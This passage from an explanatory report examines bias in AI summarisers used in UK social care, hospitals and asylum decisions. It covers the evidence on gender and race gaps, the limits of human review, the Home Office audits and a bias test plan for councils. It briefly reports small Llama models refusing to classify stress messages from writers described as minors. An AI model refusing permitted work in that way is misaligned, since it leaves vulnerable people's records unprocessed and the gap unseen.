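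Gemma 3 did show a possible gap in the first pain experiment. When only a name indicated the patient's identity, it rated every other group's pain slightly higher than white men's, by up to 0.12 points. Most of the gap came from one of the two white male names, Greg Baker, which received lower ratings than any other name. The ratings for Todd Walsh were similar to those for the other groups. If Young and Matthews had used only Greg Baker, they might have concluded that Gemma 3 rates white men's pain lower than other groups'.

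They also ran Gemma 3 both as a compressed copy on their own computer and as a more precise copy on a commercial service. When the cases stated race and sex, the compressed copy gave the white male patient the higher opioid dose in 6% of answers, and the more precise copy did so in 31%. The software and the format of the instructions also differed, so the compression may not be the cause. Whatever the cause, a council can't assume that the results of testing Gemma on one system will hold on another.

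MedGemma, Google's medical version of Gemma, also did comparatively well. It lost the least accuracy in the test by Gourabathina and colleagues, and it changed its answer least often in the test by Deb Purkayastha and colleagues, though still in 16% of comparisons. But Young and Matthews cite a recruitment study by Kitahara and Yamaguchi in which the language of job advertisements triggered gender and racial bias in six models, including Gemma 3.

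On balance, these results make Google's prediction somewhat more plausible, but they don't test it. The first Gemma model left health terms out of women's summaries and wrote about "the text" instead of the person. A later version could do both of these things and still give men and women the same pain ratings.

### Which groups have researchers tested?

The studies discussed so far cover the following groups:

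| Group | Summaries | Other health tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Care notes, news articles, life stories | Pain, triage, exam questions |
| Black and white people | Life stories | Discharge instructions, pain, triage, exam questions |
| Hispanic people | – | Discharge instructions, pain, triage, exam questions |
| Asian people | – | Discharge instructions, pain, triage |
| American Indian and Native Hawaiian people | – | Triage |
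| People whose pronoun is "they" | – | Exam questions |
| Different age groups | Medical research | Messages about mental health |

The evidence on race in summaries comes from three small models and one set of American interviews. Rickman's swap test changed only gender, so it can't show whether Gemma or Llama 3 also understates the needs of Black or Asian people in English care records.

The evidence on age shows whether summaries of medical research mention the patients' age group, not whether they understate an older person's needs. *HALF* found that age can also affect whether a model answers at all. When two small Llama models classified messages about stress, their scores fell by about 35 points if the prompt described the writer as a minor, mainly because the models refused to answer. For older writers, the scores fell by about 2 and 6 points. If a summariser refused to process a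 record about a distressed teenager, an evaluator who scored only completed summaries would miss the problem.

The table doesn't cover disability, although many people have a care record because of one. A swap test can't easily measure this bias because a disability often causes the needs the summary should convey. If an evaluator replaces a learning disability with a physical one, the person needs different help, so the two summaries should differ. Comparing each summary with its own record is more promising, since it could show whether a model understates the needs of people with learning disabilities more than those of people with physical disabilities.

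## Can human review catch the shift, and what should be tested before use?

Human review can catch false statements and some softened ones, but it can't show that a summariser plays down one group's needs more than another's. The social worker who checks Mrs Hall's summary has no matching summary about Mr Hall to compare it with, and may well approve softened wording because it contains no false statement.

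Reading many summaries doesn't reliably reveal the shift. Suppose a model softens a need in 20% of summaries about women and 10% of those about men. A social worker who reads 30 of each and notices every case still has an 18% chance of finding at least as many among the men's summaries as among the women's. Even if a pattern is visible, it could come from differences between the men's and women's records.

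Reviewers who have met the person are best placed to notice an omission, but they can also miss it because they remember what was left out. Someone who watched Mrs Hall struggle to wash may read "some help" and picture what they saw, which a manager reading the same words can't do. When a tool condenses years of notes for a new worker, nobody checking the summary has that memory, and they can find an omission only by reading the file that the summary should have replaced.

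### How social workers check AI output

In February 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, published a study of AI transcription tools, which turn recorded conversations into notes, summaries and official documents. Its researchers carried out 39 interviews across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, according to Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care*. Most interviewees were social workers who had used the tools, one of the researchers said in CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* The study therefore provides little evidence about staff who avoid them.

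In *Scribe and prejudice*, Parker (2026), the institute's associate director, writes that some social workers spent a few minutes checking a transcript or summary and others spent hours. They described catching mistakes such as "gibberish" around names and false reports of suicidal ideation, which stand out to anyone who knows the person. Parker suggests that slight but persistent gender bias might be harder to spot. The interviews didn't measure what reviewers miss, but the suggestion is very plausible because a single softened phrase looks like an ordinary choice of words.

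Extra layers of review don't necessarily catch understated need. In the webinar, the head of social work at Dumfries and Galloway Council said staff there must edit every AI-written note. First-line managers then check that records are personal to the child or family and don't look as though AI wrote them. A summary that played down a need in warm, personal prose would pass both checks.

Human review matters for public trust. The Administrative Fairness Lab at the University of York randomly assigned 1,127 carers to one of three scenarios, in which a social worker took notes by hand, used an AI summary after checking it, or used one unchecked. In slides published by CELCIS, the researchers report that carers were fairly happy with the AI notes if a human checked them, and strongly disliked the unchecked version. Their confidence in checking is reasonable for errors, but nobody has shown that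 checking also catches understated needs.

Reviewers may do better if asked specifically about omissions. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared summaries of 100 hospital stays written by doctors and by language models. Reviewers who didn't know which were which gave them similar ratings for overall quality, but rated the models' summaries as less comprehensive. An overall quality rating alone would not have shown this difference.

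### What councils measure

According to Parker, 85 local authorities were using the same AI transcription tool in 2025. Tight budgets encourage councils to adopt tools quickly, with light pilots and sometimes reduced procurement checks. Councils also have no detailed information on how the tools compare for accuracy or bias. Eichler (2026) reports in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* that councils' assessments put efficiency ahead of outcomes for people. Some employers let social workers use generative AI without any guidance, according to Social Work England's *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work*.

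The government's announcement of its November 2026 guidance also concentrates on time. The Department of Health and Social Care reports that an AI tool piloted in Swindon reduced the average assessment conversation from 90 minutes to 30 and the write-up from four hours to one and a half. These large savings could mean that staff no longer stop to take notes, or that people get less time to explain what they can't do, and measuring time alone doesn't show which.

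Hospitals can't assume a regulator has done the testing either. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that the NHS uses 27 AI scribes (tools that draft clinical notes from conversations), and that none is regulated as a medical device.

### How the Home Office checks asylum summaries

The UK Home Office is a rare example of a public body that has checked a sample of AI summaries in live use. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses interview transcripts for the officials who decide asylum claims. The tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, and all asylum caseworkers have had it since April 2026, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group.

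*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July, of which 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. The other 19 are unexplained, though reviewers may have flagged them without failing them. In a second review, 30 of 56 summaries failed. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* gives the same totals for both reviews.

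The criteria for failure matter more than the failure rate. According to a Home Office reply that Illingworth quotes, a summary fails if specialists judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for consistency with the facts. They also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score can't fail a summary by itself. A reviewer could still judge a summary useless if it omitted the central event, but one that turned "soldiers beat me for three days" into "the claimant had difficulties with the authorities" might pass as consistent and useful for orientation.

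The Open Rights Group contrasts the 22% with the 9% of summaries that specialists rejected in the Home Office's earlier pilot. The comparison is weak because the 9% came from a different test, in which specialists rejected summaries for inaccurate or missing information. The group also estimates that the specialists checked only 0.3% of summaries. This assumes a total of about 70,000, based on the Home Office's caseload, but the department hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool wrote.

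None of the published results compare groups of claimants. The independent borders inspector may examine the tools next year, according to a WIRED story covered in Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

### Does a milder summary change the decision?

Goodman, Yi and Morgan's 2024 JAMA viewpoint called for common standards that go beyond accuracy, including tests for small but clinically important errors and for sycophancy (a model's tendency to give users what they seem to want). It also called for clinical tests of a summariser's harms and benefits before widespread release, according to EHRIntelligence. Such tests would measure what readers do with a summary as well as what it contains.

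The Home Office pilot came fairly close to this. In the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), officials with AI summaries logged 334 cases and a comparison group without them logged 95. Reviewers sampled decisions from both groups, and a similar proportion of each sample passed a quality check. None of the 11 officials interviewed after the second phase felt the summaries had influenced their decisions.

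This is only weak evidence that a softened summary does no harm. Specialists had read every summary and removed the 9% they rejected, so the officials never saw the worst ones. The pilot compared having a summary with not having one, not a milder summary with a stronger one. It found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but was too small to test every group. People also often don't know what has influenced them.

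Officials with summaries also reported getting through transcripts 23 minutes faster, a saving of 32%, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. Illingworth argues that summaries save time only to the extent that they replace the transcript. The saving could also come from knowing what to look for in the transcript, which would be harmless. In a parliamentary answer (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*), the government states that officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. If they do, they have a chance to correct a first impression that was too mild. A manager sorting 40 referrals by urgency may have no such rule.

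Neither this pilot nor Rickman's audit linked a softened summary to a decision about someone's care. The vignette experiment on stigmatizing notes shows that wording can change treatment, but it tested hostile notes rather than softened ones. A council should therefore treat a severity gap as a risk to people's services, not as proof that anyone has lost them.

### What official guidance asks for

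The Department for Education and the Department of Health and Social Care jointly published the November guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026). It is mainly for local authorities and covers children's and adults' care. It is non-statutory, so it can't by itself legally oblige a council to test summaries for bias. The two departments describe it as a foundation and expect to add resources.

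*Using AI in adult social care* (Department of Health and Social Care, September 2026), a page for care providers, has a section on AI-written care plans and assessments. The section requires a member of staff to review an AI-assisted plan "to make sure it's accurate" and the organisation to comply with data protection law. It doesn't mention comparing plans for women and men, so a provider could follow it exactly and still approve every plan that understates need.

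Equality law gives councils a stronger reason to test. Public bodies in Britain must consider how their work affects people of different sexes, races and ages, and other protected groups. *Artificial intelligence in public services* (2025), a guide from the equality regulator, the EHRC, explains how this duty applies to AI. The Local Government Association's *Responsibly buying AI* tells buyers to assess the effect on equality before they start and throughout the purchase.

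An assessment on paper can't replace a test, though. The Home Office completed equality assessments for its asylum tools and concluded that they complied with the duty, but admitted in the same document that the pilot was too small to test outcomes for every group. According to a legal opinion commissioned by the Open Rights Group, the tools may not meet the duty. Results from a swap test would give both sides firmer evidence.

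### A test plan for a council or hospital

The following plan combines the methods with the fewest known weaknesses. The numbers are illustrations, and a small pilot should replace them.

1. Collect about 300 local records of the kind the tool will summarise, including long ones, and keep them inside approved systems.
2. Make a swap pair from each record and have staff read a sample of the pairs. Send records without a fair swap, such as those about domestic violence, to expert reviewers instead.
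3. List each record's key facts once, before anyone sees a summary, and mark the critical ones.
4. Write down the largest acceptable gaps and what will happen if the tool exceeds them.
5. Summarise each version five times in the product that staff will use, with the same template and length setting.
6. Calculate completeness for each group, and have raters who don't know the person's gender score the severity of each need in the record and the summary.
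7. Read every summary that omits a critical fact.

The limits might look like this:

| Measure | Example of a limit |
|---|---|
| Severity gap between women and men | 0.1 points on the 0 to 4 scale |
| Average softening for either group | 0.2 points |
| Completeness gap between women and men | 3 percentage points |
| Summaries that omit a critical fact | 1 in 100 for either group |

Without the second limit, a tool that understates everyone's needs equally would pass. People who know the service should set the values before seeing any results.

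With 300 pairs, five runs and the variances from the earlier sample-size example, the 90% confidence interval for an equivalence test extends about 0.06 points either side of the measured severity gap. The tool therefore passes if women's needs sound 0.02 points milder and fails if they sound 0.17 points milder. A measured gap of 0.06 points is inconclusive, and the council would need more records.

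Transcription tools need an extra step because they start from speech, and swapped transcripts test only the summarising. If the product accepts only audio, actors can record the same script. Their voices will differ in more than gender, so the council should use several actors of each gender.

The council can also run a cheap test of how often its reviewers catch understated needs, which the interviews with social workers couldn't show. It could soften one need in each of 50 summaries, mix them with 50 unaltered ones, and ask staff to check them all in the time they would normally have. If staff catch only ten of the 50 altered summaries, the council shouldn't count human review as protection against understatement.

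A pass applies only to the version tested. The council should rerun the pairs whenever the supplier changes the model, the instructions, the template or the hosting service, and the contract should require the supplier to announce these changes. The council should also rerun the pairs every few months in case a change goes unannounced. Keeping some pairs secret from the supplier prevents it from adjusting the product to pass them.

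This is a lot of work for one council. Parker proposes a national centre to assess AI tools in public services. Since 85 authorities use the same product, it would make sense to do most of the testing once and share the results. Each council would then need only a smaller check on its own notes and settings.

### What to do if the test finds a gap

Switching to another model is the simplest response, and Rickman's results for Llama 3 suggest that it can work. The council has to run the whole test on the replacement, including the limit on average softening, because a model can close the gap by becoming vaguer about men. If the supplier doesn't offer a choice of model, the council may have to change products.

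Masking gender means replacing names, titles and pronouns before the model reads the record and restoring them in the summary. If the masking is perfect, both records in a swap pair become identical, so any remaining gap between their summaries must be noise. But the swap test then passes by design, so it can't detect bias from clues that the program didn't mask or from the way social workers write about women. Masking can also cause errors, because if a woman and her daughter both become "they", the summary may attribute the daughter's fall to the mother. And gender is sometimes relevant, as with some blood test results. Masking is a reasonable temporary measure for short records about one person, but a poor permanent solution.

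The model could fill in a form with one field for each need, such as the ten outcomes in the English eligibility regulations, instead of writing free prose. For washing, it might have to choose between "manages alone", "sometimes needs help", "needs help every time", "cannot do it even with help" and "not recorded", and copy the sentence from the record that supports its choice. An omission then shows up as "not recorded", which a reviewer can question. The model could still choose a lower level for women, but these choices are easy to count across swap pairs without an LLM judge. The main drawback is that the form can miss needs outside the list, so it should include a free-text field for risks such as abuse.

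Links from each summary sentence to its source make softened wording much easier to spot, because the reviewer sees "cannot wash without help" next to "needs some help with washing". The asylum pilot's designers left out such links to keep the tool simple, and some officials told the Home Office that this was why they saved little time. Because an omitted fact has no summary sentence to link from, a better design would also highlight unused parts of the record, starting with diagnoses, risks and words such as "cannot".

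Telling the model to treat everyone equally is easy, but it may have no effect or make the summaries worse. An instruction to avoid inaccuracies made summaries of scientific papers worse. The council should retest the tool whenever it changes the instructions, as it would for a new version.

If only one change can be made, fixed fields with copied sentences are probably the best choice. They address both omission and softer wording, and they help everyone whose needs the tool understates, not only the group that fared worse in the test. Until the tool passes a retest, managers shouldn't use its summaries to decide who gets a visit first.
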